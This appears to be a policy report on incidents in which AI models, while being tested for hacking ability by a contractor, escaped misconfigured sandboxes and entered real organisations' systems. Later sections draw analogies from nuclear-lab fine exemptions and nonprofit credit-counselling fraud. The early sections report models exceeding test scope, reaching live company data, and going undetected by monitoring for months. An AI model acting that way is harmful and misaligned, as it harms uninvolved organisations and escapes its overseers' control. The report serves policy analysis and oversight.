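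Anthropic found the problem itself, in a review of 141,006 test runs that it began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In six of the runs, a model had entered the systems of three real organisations, with the earliest incident in April. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July and contacted the three organisations the same day, though it had reached only two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic wrote that both it and Irregular could have checked more carefully, but that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

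Irregular then alerted OpenAI on 29 July. In its disclosure of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) blamed a misconfiguration in the testing environment. It said the affected third parties knew about the incident but did not say who had told them.

Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, after the news site The Information reported it. Its spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Irregular, which had told Meta about the breach, replied publicly that this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed. Meta promised a full retrospective.

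Google's case dated from May. Irregular told Google about it at the end of July, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*, which relays a Wall Street Journal article. Google notified the three companies and federal authorities but did not tell the public until the Journal asked in September. It thought public disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. Google compared the incidents to a bug bounty, in which outsiders look for security flaws and report them. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bounties invite people to look.

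| Developer | Who alerted the developer | Who told the affected organisations | Whom the developer held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own staff, 23–24 July | Anthropic, from 27 July | Both firms, though it treated the fixes as its own job |
| OpenAI | Irregular, 29 July | Not stated | The set-up of the testing environment |
| Meta | Irregular, date not stated | Not stated | Irregular |
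| Google | Irregular, end of July | Google, date not stated | Nobody by name, but it worked with Irregular on changes |

OpenAI's disclosure also covers a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, but did not clearly tell them how they could use it. Models went beyond the scope of the test in 19 cases, two of which involved an OpenAI model. The institute noticed this on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers while the test was still running, whereas the first of the Irregular incidents went unnoticed for about three months.

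### Irregular's account

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to the name of a fictional company. Its engineers normally check that an invented name does not belong to a real organisation, but this one matched a little-known web domain, which Irregular attributes to "human oversight". Because the environment mistakenly had internet access, a few models went to the real site. Irregular said it had fixed the fault before the first public disclosure and made sure the affected parties were notified.

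Irregular also explained why it had missed the problem for so long. Its clients usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and each round of testing involves thousands of simulations. Monitoring software helps little because the models are supposed to behave like attackers, so it flags much of their legitimate activity. Irregular put the rate of incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's count of six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is consistent with that, although the two firms may not have counted the same kinds of run.

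Irregular's claim that every disclosure goes back to a single test scenario is harder to accept. Anthropic described three scenarios, and the shared name explains only the first. The internet connection was common to all three, and it is a more serious failure than an unlucky choice of name because it could have affected any test in the same environment.

A critic quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site, complained that Irregular gave no dates and named nobody responsible for the corrections. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) places Irregular's report before Google's confirmation. If so, readers of Irregular's account could not have known that Google was affected.

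### California's definition of a critical safety incident

SB 53, the only state law in force at the time, defines a critical safety incident in four ways. The tests compare with that definition as follows, based on the facts the companies have disclosed.

| Kind of incident in SB 53 | The tests with Irregular |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or injury results | No reported access to weights and no reported injury |
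| Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Probably not |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | No reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to evade controls, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this | No reported deception of a developer |

The second kind comes closest. The enacted text, as reproduced by AGORA, defines catastrophic risk to include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the models arguably did that. But the risk must also meet the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The more natural reading is that a risk of mass casualties materialises only when the casualties occur, and several hundred rows of data fall far short of that. Still, a lawyer could argue that the resulting "harm" need not be that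 large, because the clause sets no minimum.

This is an interpretation of the statute, and neither the state's Office of Emergency Services nor its attorney general appears to have ruled publicly on the tests. The closest thing to an official view is Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", such as the recent hackings. This request suggests he did not think the law already covered them.

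If the incidents had qualified, the developers would have been responsible for reporting them. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", so it does not matter whose machines the model was running on. Anthropic would have had until 8 August, 15 days after it identified the incidents. OpenAI learned of its case on 29 July and would have had until 13 August.

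The deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. If a tester found a breach in May and told its client in July, the developer would have until August to report it, unless a court treated the tester's knowledge as the developer's own. There is no evidence that Irregular delayed in this way, and Anthropic says neither firm knew until Anthropic's own review in July. But the rule gives developers no reason to insist on fast reports from their contractors.

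A report to the state would not have told the public much either. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027, so Google could have complied fully and still kept its case out of the news.

SB 53 did not bind Irregular, because Irregular had neither trained the models nor initiated their training. Giving Irregular a model to test was not deployment, so the tests did not trigger a transparency report. Irregular could have reported the incidents voluntarily through the channel the state must provide for the public, subject to any confidentiality terms with its clients. The organisations whose systems the models entered could still try to sue Irregular for negligence.

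The Act reaches contractors indirectly. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If the framework promised that outside testers would work in sealed environments, the developer could be fined for a breach of that promise. A vaguer framework would carry less legal risk.

### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

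The last item makes the EU's definition wider than California's. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so Anthropic's worst incident might count if the database held personal data about Europeans. Anthropic has not named the organisations or described the data, so outsiders can't tell whether it does. The other items don't seem to apply, since none of the companies has reported an injury or an infrastructure failure.

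A second difficulty is that Irregular describes its work as testing before release, and Article 2(8) excludes testing from the Act until a model goes on the market. The Commission might answer that once a model is on the market, the provider's duties cover its whole life, including earlier tests. That argument would be stronger for tests on models already available in Europe.

Some developers have made more specific promises in the Code of Practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among those that signed the Code's chapter on safety and security. Signatories of that chapter must send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, but the Act still binds the company if it offers a model with systemic risk in the EU.

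Irregular had no duty to report under the Act because it does not put a model on the market under its own name and so is not a provider. Like the analysis of SB 53, this is an interpretation of the text. The Commission does not seem to have said publicly whether the incidents were reportable.

### What the companies and officials changed

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added explicit limits in the model's instructions, checks that the environment is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a test. It also promised stricter checks on its suppliers.

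OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, approves internet access, sets conditions for stopping, and receives notice of incidents. A testing contract would contain terms like these, but none of the developers' announcements includes contract language. Irregular disabled the faulty test, expanded its manual review of what models do, and promised to recheck invented names before each run. It is also writing a white paper on safe testing but has not given a publication date.

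Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, wrote to Meta on 7 August and called such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked when Meta had notified the affected organisation, whether it had told any federal agency, and who could approve tests with reduced safeguards. She also addressed her questions about Irregular's environment to Meta, and wanted answers by 7 September. She called for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure.

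On 4 September the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint safety pact that third parties would verify, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Newsom also signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that month. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organisations and AB 1405 as a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

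The recommendations that Newsom had ordered came out on 18 November. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists several of them, including a broader duty to report incidents, a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. If a 48-hour rule had covered these events, Anthropic would have had to report by 26 July, the day before it contacted the organisations whose systems its models had entered. The recommendations have no legal force, but legislators could introduce bills based on them from 7 December, when they were due back in Sacramento.

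### The case for and against duties on testers

Placing duties directly on testing firms could reduce outside testing. The firms are much smaller than their clients, and a $1 million fine that a large developer would barely notice could ruin a university team or a small nonprofit. Testers might refuse the riskiest and most informative work. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet, and a firm liable for every accident would be tempted to test without it.

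Because SB 53 does not require developers to use outside testers, some might also bring the work in-house if testers had to report their clients' incidents to the state. Outsiders would then be less likely to learn of a failure. In-house testing would not necessarily be safer, given that OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment to attack Hugging Face.

Testers, however, often know things nobody else does. Once Anthropic had raised the alarm, only Irregular could work out which other clients' models had used the same environment. It told OpenAI within two days, so a legal duty to warn every affected client within 72 hours would have added almost nothing to its work in that case. The same duty could extend to the organisations whose systems a model had entered, since neither OpenAI nor Meta has said who told those organisations. Protecting reports made in good faith would remove much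 of the deterrent to reporting, which comes mainly from fines and liability for the accident itself.

A duty to report might even strengthen a tester's position with its clients. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they keep getting work. A firm that is required to report can tell a client so before the test begins. To address the same pressure, the November recommendations suggest that state officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors. They also suggest that the state license auditors and withdraw licences from those that lack independence or technical skill. However, a licensing rule written only for auditors could leave out a company like Irregular, because a firm that measures a model's hacking ability under a private contract might not count as an auditor.

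## Nonprofit contractors at US nuclear laboratories

The US Department of Energy owns the laboratories where the government designs nuclear weapons and does much of its physics research, but universities, nonprofits and companies run them under contract. In 1988 Congress excused some of these operators from fines for breaking nuclear safety rules, and it ended the exemption for new contracts in 2005. Officials still calculated and published the fines the exempt operators would have owed, so outsiders can see which operators benefited and how much they saved.

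### Indemnity in exchange for fines

Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has allowed the government to indemnify its nuclear contractors, meaning that it pays the damages if they cause an accident, because a plutonium accident could cost more than any university owns. In 1988 Congress extended this protection and made it mandatory for every contractor at risk, according to the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (*DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened*, 1999). In exchange, the Department of Energy gained the power to fine contractors that broke its nuclear safety rules.

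Section 2282a of title 42 of the U.S. Code lets the Department of Energy fine anyone who has signed an indemnity agreement with it, as well as their subcontractors and suppliers. The maximum fine was $100,000 per violation until the Department raised it to $110,000 in 1997 to adjust for inflation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Because liability follows from a signed contract, the Department rarely has to argue about who is responsible, whereas a regulator enforcing the AI laws might.

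The 1988 law exempted seven operators by name, each only for the laboratories it then ran:

- the University of California, for Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Lawrence Berkeley
- the University of Chicago, for Argonne
- Princeton University, for its plasma physics laboratory
- Universities Research Association, a consortium of universities, for Fermilab
- Associated Universities, another nonprofit, for Brookhaven
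- Battelle Memorial Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, for Pacific Northwest
- the telephone company AT&T, for Sandia

Congress also told the Secretary of Energy to decide whether other nonprofit educational institutions should have their fines cancelled automatically. The Department's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (1993), in the Code of Federal Regulations, extended automatic cancellation to these institutions, which included Stanford, Iowa State and Notre Dame.

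AT&T's place on the list makes more sense given the main reason for the exemption. In 1988 the Department reimbursed the laboratory operators' costs but paid them no fee, so they earned nothing from the contracts that could have covered a fine. GAO also found that members of Congress feared for the universities' other assets. A university might have to pay a fine with money meant for teaching, and might prefer to give up running the laboratory. This concern was reasonable at the time, because the government wanted the universities' scientists and the universities could manage without the contracts.

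The exemption covered only fines. The operators still had to follow the safety rules, and the Department could still investigate them.

Relying on a list of names produced odd results, because a laboratory's exemption could end when its contractor changed, even though its radioactive material was just as dangerous. Sandia's exemption ended when Lockheed Martin took over from AT&T, and the Department fined Lockheed Martin $56,250 in 1997 over workers' exposure to radiation. At Brookhaven, Associated Universities was exempt, but its nonprofit successor, Brookhaven Science Associates, was not, because it was neither on the list nor an educational institution.

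### Waived fines at Los Alamos and Livermore

The University of California ran both laboratories that design nuclear warheads, and both had repeated safety problems. The Department or its weapons agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), calculated the following fines but could not collect them.

| Notice | Laboratory | Main violations | Fine waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and July 1998 | Livermore | Radiation doses above the limits at a shredding facility; repeated breaches of rules against uncontrolled nuclear reactions | $313,125 |
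| September 1998 | Los Alamos | Poor work controls and monitoring of contamination | $112,500 |
| December 2002 | Los Alamos | Unauthorised storage of radioactive waste from 1996 to 2001 | $220,000 |
| April 2003 | Los Alamos | Poor handling of plutonium-contaminated piping, and other failures | $385,000 |
| June 2004 | Los Alamos | Radiation doses above the annual limit for two workers | $770,000 |
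| February 2006 | Livermore | Workers' intake of radioactive material, and long-standing failures | $588,500 |
| February 2007 | Los Alamos | Fifteen violations in 2005, one involving contamination outside the site | $1,100,000 |

These fines total about $3.5 million. The 1998 figures come from GAO and the later ones from official notices, including NNSA's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty $220,000* (2002) and *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty of $588,500* (2006), and the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Cites Los Alamos National Laboratory for Price Anderson Violations* (2003).

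The 2004 case shows how the waiver worked. In August 2003, two Los Alamos workers were checking an inventory when radioactive material escaped from a container that had deteriorated in storage. They received estimated doses of 10 and 7.5 rem, above the annual limit of 5. The laboratory had noted in 1996 that such containers could degrade, but it had no procedure for inspecting them. According to NNSA's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty $770,000* (2004), the release could have been orders of magnitude larger.

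NNSA was lenient in 2003 because the laboratory promised to improve, but in 2004 it raised several of the violations to the most serious level. The 2003 fine was $385,000, for seven violations at $55,000 each (an eighth, minor violation added nothing). The 2004 fine was $770,000, for seven violations at $110,000 each. The university paid neither fine.

NNSA still had other ways to put pressure on the laboratory. The university had to answer the notice and enter its corrective actions in a tracking system. The laboratory had to report monthly to the local federal office and quarterly to headquarters. NNSA also considered the accident in its annual evaluation. The Department generally announced such cases publicly, which matters to a university that relies on its reputation.

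These measures did not prevent the next accident. In July 2005 americium, a radioactive metal, spread beyond the Los Alamos site and required clean-up in three states. In the NNSA's *Preliminary Notice of Violation and Proposed Civil Penalty of $1,100,000* (2007), the acting administrator wrote that the fine would have been the largest in the programme's history. He added that he might otherwise have charged for several days of each of the five worst violations, at $220,000 or more per violation, which would have raised the total to at least $1.65 million. He decided against it partly because the contract had recently changed hands, and remarked that the amount was "waived in any case". The published figures may therefore understate what a contractor without a waiver would have owed.

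The record does not prove that the exemption caused the problems at Los Alamos, because companies that had to pay fines also broke the rules repeatedly. GAO's list includes Lockheed Martin, for a continuing pattern of failures at its Idaho site, and Westinghouse, for repeated failures at Savannah River. The $1.1 million in waived fines was also small, at less than a tenth of one percent of the roughly $1.2 billion that Los Alamos cost to run in 1999. Still, the university had less reason to prevent violations than if it had paid the fines, and by exempting it, the government gave up the chance to find out whether larger fines would help.

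The same university could be fined for failing to protect classified information. Under the Department's security rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the exempt operators lost their protection from these fines once they signed a new or extended contract after 5 October 1999. NNSA proposed fining the university $3 million after a subcontractor's employee copied and removed classified material from Los Alamos, according to Government Technology. Yet under the same contract, the university could not be fined for exposing its workers to radiation. There is no obvious reason why security fines would threaten a university's assets less than radiation safety fines.

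### The 1999 review

The House Commerce Committee asked GAO whether the exemption was still necessary. GAO found that the Department of Energy had taken 33 enforcement actions since 1996 and assessed $1.8 million in penalties. Exempt contractors did not pay about $605,000 of that, or 33 percent.

The $605,625 total seems to include $37,500 for Petsco & Son, a for-profit subcontractor at Brookhaven whose workers had entered contaminated areas without adequate training or protective clothing. Without it, the penalties that GAO lists against exempt universities and nonprofits come to $568,125. The exemption covered the seven operators' subcontractors, even for-profit ones, as the Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (2008) later confirmed. The original argument about university assets did not apply to a company like this.

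The Department had just recommended keeping the exemption. In March 1999 it proposed extending the exemption to all nonprofit contractors and subcontractors and removing it from for-profit subcontractors and suppliers. The Department gave three reasons, and GAO disputed all of them.

The Department argued first that universities would not risk their own assets to pay fines. GAO replied that the contracts had changed and that contractors could now pay fines from their fees. For 1999, all but one of the contractors running the main sites could earn a fee, up to $8 million at Los Alamos and $6.4 million at Livermore. The Secretary could also reduce any fine to the amount of the fee.

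The Department also thought its contracts already gave it enough control over nonprofits. GAO pointed to Livermore, which received 96 percent of its available fee in 1998 despite $313,125 in assessed fines. For 1999, the university could lose at most $252,000 of its Livermore fee for poor health and safety performance. At Brookhaven, radioactive tritium had leaked into groundwater that supplied nearby residents, but the Department consistently rated the operator's safety work good or excellent. It eventually ended that contract, a far heavier penalty than any fine, but one it could hardly use for ordinary violations.

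The Department's third argument was that other regulators were similarly lenient towards nonprofits. GAO answered that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, set lower fines for nonprofits but did collect them. Princeton had paid the Commission $2,000 in 1985 after an employee received too much radiation. California had also collected more than $88,000 in fines from the University of California over hazardous waste at Livermore and Berkeley, but the Department reimbursed the university under its contract, so federal taxpayers bore the cost.

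GAO recommended that the Secretary end the exemption created by the Department's own rule, and suggested that Congress consider ending both that exemption and the one in statute. The Department agreed with most of the report but replied that the exemption was ultimately a matter for Congress. That was true only of the statutory exemption, because the Secretary could have repealed the rule, which protected universities such as Stanford.

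The universities' views appear in the review mainly through the Department's account, and Stanford's is the clearest. Stanford ran its accelerator laboratory for no fee and, according to the Department, wanted none because a fee would be inconsistent with its role as a university research organisation. The original argument from 1988 still held for Stanford, whose contract brought in no money to pay a fine, but it no longer held for the University of California, which could earn $16 million in fees from its three laboratories that year.

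### A cap in place of the exemption

GAO's *Department of Energy*, its March 2000 testimony on H.R. 3383, describes the bill, which would have ended the exemption. In the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, Congress repealed the list of exempt operators and the provision for cancelling universities' fines, and replaced them with a cap. A not-for-profit contractor's fines in a year may not exceed the fees it receives that year under the contract in question.

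The new protection covers more organisations than the old one but is weaker. Any contractor, subcontractor or supplier qualifies if none of its net earnings benefit a private individual or a for-profit company. Brookhaven Science Associates, for example, could have qualified under a new contract. A for-profit subcontractor no longer gains protection by working for a university, because each organisation must meet the definition itself.

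In 2008 the Department proposed rules under which a nonprofit's fines and contractual fee deductions for a government fiscal year could not together exceed the fee it earned that year. If NNSA had already withheld an operator's whole fee for poor performance, it could not also impose a fine. The cap is very low for some operators. On 1999 terms, Princeton could earn a fee of only $10,000 from its $58 million laboratory, so its fines for a year could not have exceeded $10,000. Stanford's cap would have been zero.

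Congress left contracts from before 8 August 2005 under the old rules, so an operator's exemption depended on the date of its contract. Three private laboratory operators questioned how the Department planned to determine that date, according to the Federal Register (2009), but the Department kept its proposal. Using an extension option in the original contract would not change the contract's date, but an extension negotiated without competition would count as a new contract. On this reading, the University of California at Lawrence Berkeley was the only one of the seven named operators still exempt in 2008, because its contract there dated from two months before the repeal.

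One operator complained that some nonprofits were worse off than either group. A nonprofit had neither an exemption nor a cap if it had an old contract, was not an educational institution, and was not on the 1988 list. The Department replied that it had to follow the wording of the statute.

### What changed after 2005

Despite fears that universities would leave, the University of California stayed at Los Alamos. Its contract ended in June 2006, and a joint venture of the university and three companies, Bechtel, BWXT and URS, took over (Good Jobs First lists the owners). Some of the venture's profits would presumably go to the companies, so it would not have met the definition of a not-for-profit and its fines would have had no cap, but the university still joined. Operating through a separate company may have helped protect the university's own assets, although the Department's rules let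 it treat a parent corporation as part of the violator when it assesses a fine.

Triad, a later operator, is led by Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California, so the cap probably applies to it. In May 2023 the Department cited Triad for at least four incidents at the plutonium facility in 2021, according to ExchangeMonitor's *LANL contractor cited by NNSA for series of plutonium facility safety violations* (2023).

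Safety violations continued at Los Alamos under both kinds of operator. There seems to be no published comparison of violations before and after the repeal. A fair comparison would be hard to make because the operator, the contract and the amount of plutonium work also changed. The repeal clearly removed a benefit to for-profit subcontractors that nobody had defended, but its effect on laboratory safety is unknown.

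### What carries over to AI developers

The federal government owned the laboratories and was their client as well as their regulator, while a state that regulates AI is usually neither the owner nor the client of the developers it regulates. When the Department of Energy could not fine the University of California, it could still inspect the buildings, demand monthly reports, cut the fee or find another operator. California has no contract with a nonprofit that trains a model for a company, so if it exempts the nonprofit, it has none of these other powers over it. The Department had also promised to pay for any accident, which gave it a financial reason to supervise its contractors. A company that hires a nonprofit to train a model has that reason only if a contract or a court makes it pay for any resulting harm.

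The dual role also had a drawback, because the Department depended on the laboratories for its weapons programme. The officials who ran the contracts gave good safety ratings to an operator with a serious leak. GAO valued the enforcement office partly because it was separate from those officials. A state AI regulator would be more independent of the developers but would know much less about what happens inside them.

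The 1988 exemption was much narrower than New York's exemption for universities under the RAISE Act. The University of California did not have to pay penalties, but it still had to follow the rules and correct its failures publicly. An exempt New York university does not have to report an accident. A legislature can therefore protect a university's finances and still get information about its safety failures. SB 53 takes a similar approach to smaller frontier developers.

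Legislators could also learn from how the exemption treats partners. A university's exemption from an AI law should not automatically cover the company that supplies its engineers, since the company has its own money and its own reasons for taking part. The 2005 definition, which depends on where the earnings go, would also deny the exemption to a joint venture that a university and an AI company set up to share profits.

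The fee cap is harder to copy. Under the FRONTIER Act, an institute could face a $10 million fine for filing an incident report ten days late. If a company had repaid the institute's costs for a training run and added a $4 million fee, a cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act would limit the fine to $4 million, which would still matter to the institute. But a lab that trained the same model on a grant or donated computing would have no fee, so it would pay nothing for the same delay. To give such a lab a reason to report on time, legislators would have to set a minimum fine or base the cap on the lab's total income.

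## Nonprofit credit counselling agencies in the United States

People who already ran for-profit businesses set up nonprofit credit counselling agencies, at least partly because the law exempted nonprofits from consumer protection rules. Indebted customers paid the agencies, which passed much of the money to companies that the same people or their associates owned. By contrast, the universities that ran nuclear laboratories were nonprofits long before Congress excused them from fines.

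### Counselling and its exemptions

Credit counsellors help people who cannot pay their debts. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Profiteering in a Non-Profit Industry* (2005), banks and credit card companies started the first agencies in the mid-1960s to reduce bankruptcies. A counsellor would go through the client's budget, often for more than an hour, and might suggest a debt management plan. Under the plan, the agency persuades the client's lenders to lower their interest rates and waive late fees, collects one monthly payment from the client, and divides it among the lenders.

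Lenders traditionally gave the agency 12 to 15 percent of the payments they received, so clients paid little. In 2002, agencies in the main national association charged an average of $23 to set up a plan and $14 a month to run it.

Nearly all agencies were tax-exempt charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers organisations with purposes such as charity, education or science, as long as insiders do not take the earnings. That status also brought other exemptions:

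- In 1996 Congress passed the Credit Repair Organizations Act to stop abuses by firms that promise, for a fee, to improve people's credit records. The Act bars these firms from charging before they have done the work, and lets customers sue. It does not cover "any nonprofit organization which is exempt from taxation under section 501(c)(3)".
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general federal ban on deceptive business practices, has no power over genuine nonprofits.
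- Some states allowed only nonprofits to offer credit counselling, and others excused nonprofits from their rules.

These exemptions made sense for the traditional agencies. A charity that taught budgeting and charged $14 a month was unlikely to cheat anyone, and compliance would have taken money from its work with clients. But a business could claim most of the benefits with one decision from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, which usually relied on what applicants told it about their plans.

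Between 1994 and 2003, 1,215 counselling agencies applied for tax-exempt status, more than 810 of them from 2000 on. The subcommittee presumed that many wanted to avoid the Credit Repair Organizations Act. But credit card debt was growing quickly, which would have attracted new agencies anyway. The histories of particular agencies are therefore better evidence of their motives than the number of applications.

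### AmeriDebt and DebtWorks

Andris Pukke ran a counselling business in Maryland until 1996, when the state ordered it to stop because it was for-profit. That December his wife, Pamela, incorporated a nonprofit agency, AmeriDebt. He was not an officer or director, but he regularly presented himself as its president.

In 1999 AmeriDebt handed the processing of its plans to DebtWorks, a new company owned solely by Andris Pukke. AmeriDebt's enrolment staff moved next door, and DebtWorks kept the old office. AmeriDebt told the subcommittee that a disinterested board had chosen DebtWorks after considering several bids. A bankruptcy examiner later found that AmeriDebt had received almost nothing for the processing rights, which earned $107 million in fees over the next four and a half years.

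AmeriDebt kept each client's first payment as a "voluntary" contribution, typically 3 percent of the client's debt. It then charged $20 to $70 a month. A client who owed $25,000 paid about $750 at the start, more than 30 times the average at a traditional agency. Jolanta Troy, a divorced mother of two who owed $30,000, sent $783, believing it would go to her card companies. AmeriDebt kept the money and refused to refund it, and she declared bankruptcy later that year. She told the Senate that she had trusted AmeriDebt because it was a nonprofit.

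AmeriDebt passed much of this income to DebtWorks as processing fees. According to the FTC's complaint, it paid DebtWorks more than $13 million in 2000, $27 million in 2001 and $35 million in 2002. These payments made up about 70 percent of DebtWorks' revenue for those years. Ten other nonprofit agencies also used DebtWorks, and most of their founders were AmeriDebt insiders or friends of Pukke. Because AmeriDebt moved the money out as payment for a service, it never had to pay a dividend.

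In November 2003 the FTC sued AmeriDebt, DebtWorks and Andris Pukke, accusing them of deceiving clients about AmeriDebt's fees, counselling and nonprofit status. It also sued Pamela Pukke, but only to recover money she had received. AmeriDebt filed for bankruptcy in 2004 and agreed in March 2005 to shut down its debt management business. The FTC said the hidden fees totalled $170 million or more.

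Andris Pukke and DebtWorks settled in January 2006 without admitting that they had broken the law. According to the FTC, the order included a $172 million judgment, suspended as long as they complied. Pukke had to leave the industry permanently and give up nearly all his assets, up to $35 million of which would go to former clients.

In 2008 the FTC sent $12.7 million to about 287,000 people, an average of $44 each. Later payments brought the total to about $16.8 million, according to the FTC's announcement of a further round. That is roughly a tenth of the hidden fees. Class-action settlements were also to return more than $7 million. The suit ended the business but came too late to recover most of the clients' money.

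### What the Senate investigation found

The subcommittee held a hearing in March 2004 and published its report in April 2005. It studied three groups in which a few companies depended on income from nonprofit agencies.

| Company or owners | Agencies served | Means of control | Company receipts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DebtWorks (Andris Pukke) | 11 nonprofits | Contracts for everything except enrolling and counselling clients; agency heads with ties to AmeriDebt or Pukke | About $109 million, 1999–2002 |
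| Amerix | 5 nonprofits | Contracts with quotas for enrolment and income | $386 million, 1998–2002 |
| John and Richard Puccio | 2 nonprofits, including Cambridge Credit Counseling, and 1 for-profit agency | The brothers ran the nonprofits and owned the companies | About $72 million, 1998–2002 |

Amerix did not own any of the five agencies, but its contracts required each one to enrol at least 30 percent of first-time callers in a plan and to produce at least $30 a month from every plan. One agency, Genesis, told the subcommittee that it wanted to offer counselling and education but could not afford to after paying Amerix.

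Amerix also found a way around the IRS's review of new charities. Between 1998 and 2003 it made presentations to almost 30 colleges and universities, proposing that they start counselling agencies. American Financial Solutions, for example, operated under the tax status of the North Seattle Community College Foundation, so it did not have to apply for its own.

Amerix said it had approached colleges because they could educate consumers. The subcommittee found no sign that Amerix's agencies taught any classes. The college did receive some money, but its share shrank as the agency grew. American Financial Solutions gave 16 percent of its $4.2 million revenue to grants and scholarships in an early year, and 0.8 percent of its $75 million revenue after buying a large portfolio of plans.

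The IRS had been slow to act, but after the hearing it selected 59 agencies for examination, and it expected its audits to cover about half of the industry's revenue. It also filed a $15 million claim against AmeriDebt, proposed revoking one agency's exemption and refused four new applications. Lenders also tightened their rules, and Citigroup stopped funding about a third of the agencies it had paid.

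Honest agencies suffered as well. The director of a traditional agency testified that lenders had cut their support because the new agencies were putting people on plans they did not need.

### The Federal Trade Commission's limit on nonprofits

The FTC could sue AmeriDebt only if AmeriDebt met the FTC Act's definition of a corporation, which covers only a body "organized to carry on business for its own profit or that of its members". AmeriDebt argued that it fell outside this definition because the complaint accused it of operating for someone else's profit.

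In *Federal Trade Commission v. Ameridebt, Inc*, Judge Messitte (2004) refused to dismiss the case, holding that neither a nonprofit charter nor tax-exempt status was enough to put an organisation beyond the FTC's reach. Courts also ask what an organisation does with its profits, whether charity is its main aim, and whether others use its nonprofit status to make money. The FTC had alleged that AmeriDebt did not teach people to manage their finances and that it operated as a common enterprise with DebtWorks and Pukke. If true, this would make it a for-profit business in practice.

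The common enterprise claim could also make DebtWorks liable for what AmeriDebt told clients. The FTC pointed to shared offices, overlapping managers and DebtWorks employees who presented themselves as AmeriDebt employees. At this stage the judge had to assume that the allegations were true, and the FTC never had to prove them because the defendants settled before trial.

However, the judge dismissed one claim against DebtWorks and Pukke, which concerned AmeriDebt's alleged failure to send clients the privacy notices that financial institutions must send their customers. Only AmeriDebt was alleged to be a financial institution, so the others could not be liable unless the FTC could show that they had specific responsibility for the notices. A court might treat a missing incident report under an AI law the same way, holding the research arm liable but not the company behind it.

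Courts still allow some FTC cases involving nonprofits. In *FTC v. Financial Education Services et al* (2023), a credit repair case, one defendant argued that the FTC could not sue him over his role at a company because the company was a nonprofit, according to ACA International, a trade association for debt collectors. A federal court in Michigan disagreed, relying on a 1999 Supreme Court decision that the FTC can act against a nonprofit that provides substantial economic benefits to its for-profit members.

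The same limit could come up in the FTC's 2026 inquiry into AI companies, since a nonprofit controls OpenAI, which received a demand for documents. It is unclear whether OpenAI or anyone else has raised it. The objection would be of little use to a developer that is itself a for-profit company.

### The credit repair exemption in court

Andrew and Kelly Zimmerman signed up with Cambridge Credit Counseling in early 2002, paying $948 a month. They cancelled after several months, owing more than when they started, and sued Cambridge and the Puccio brothers under the Credit Repair Organizations Act. The trial judge dismissed the claim because the IRS had recognised Cambridge as a tax-exempt charity. He worried that if any court could re-examine that status, no nonprofit could be sure of its legal position.

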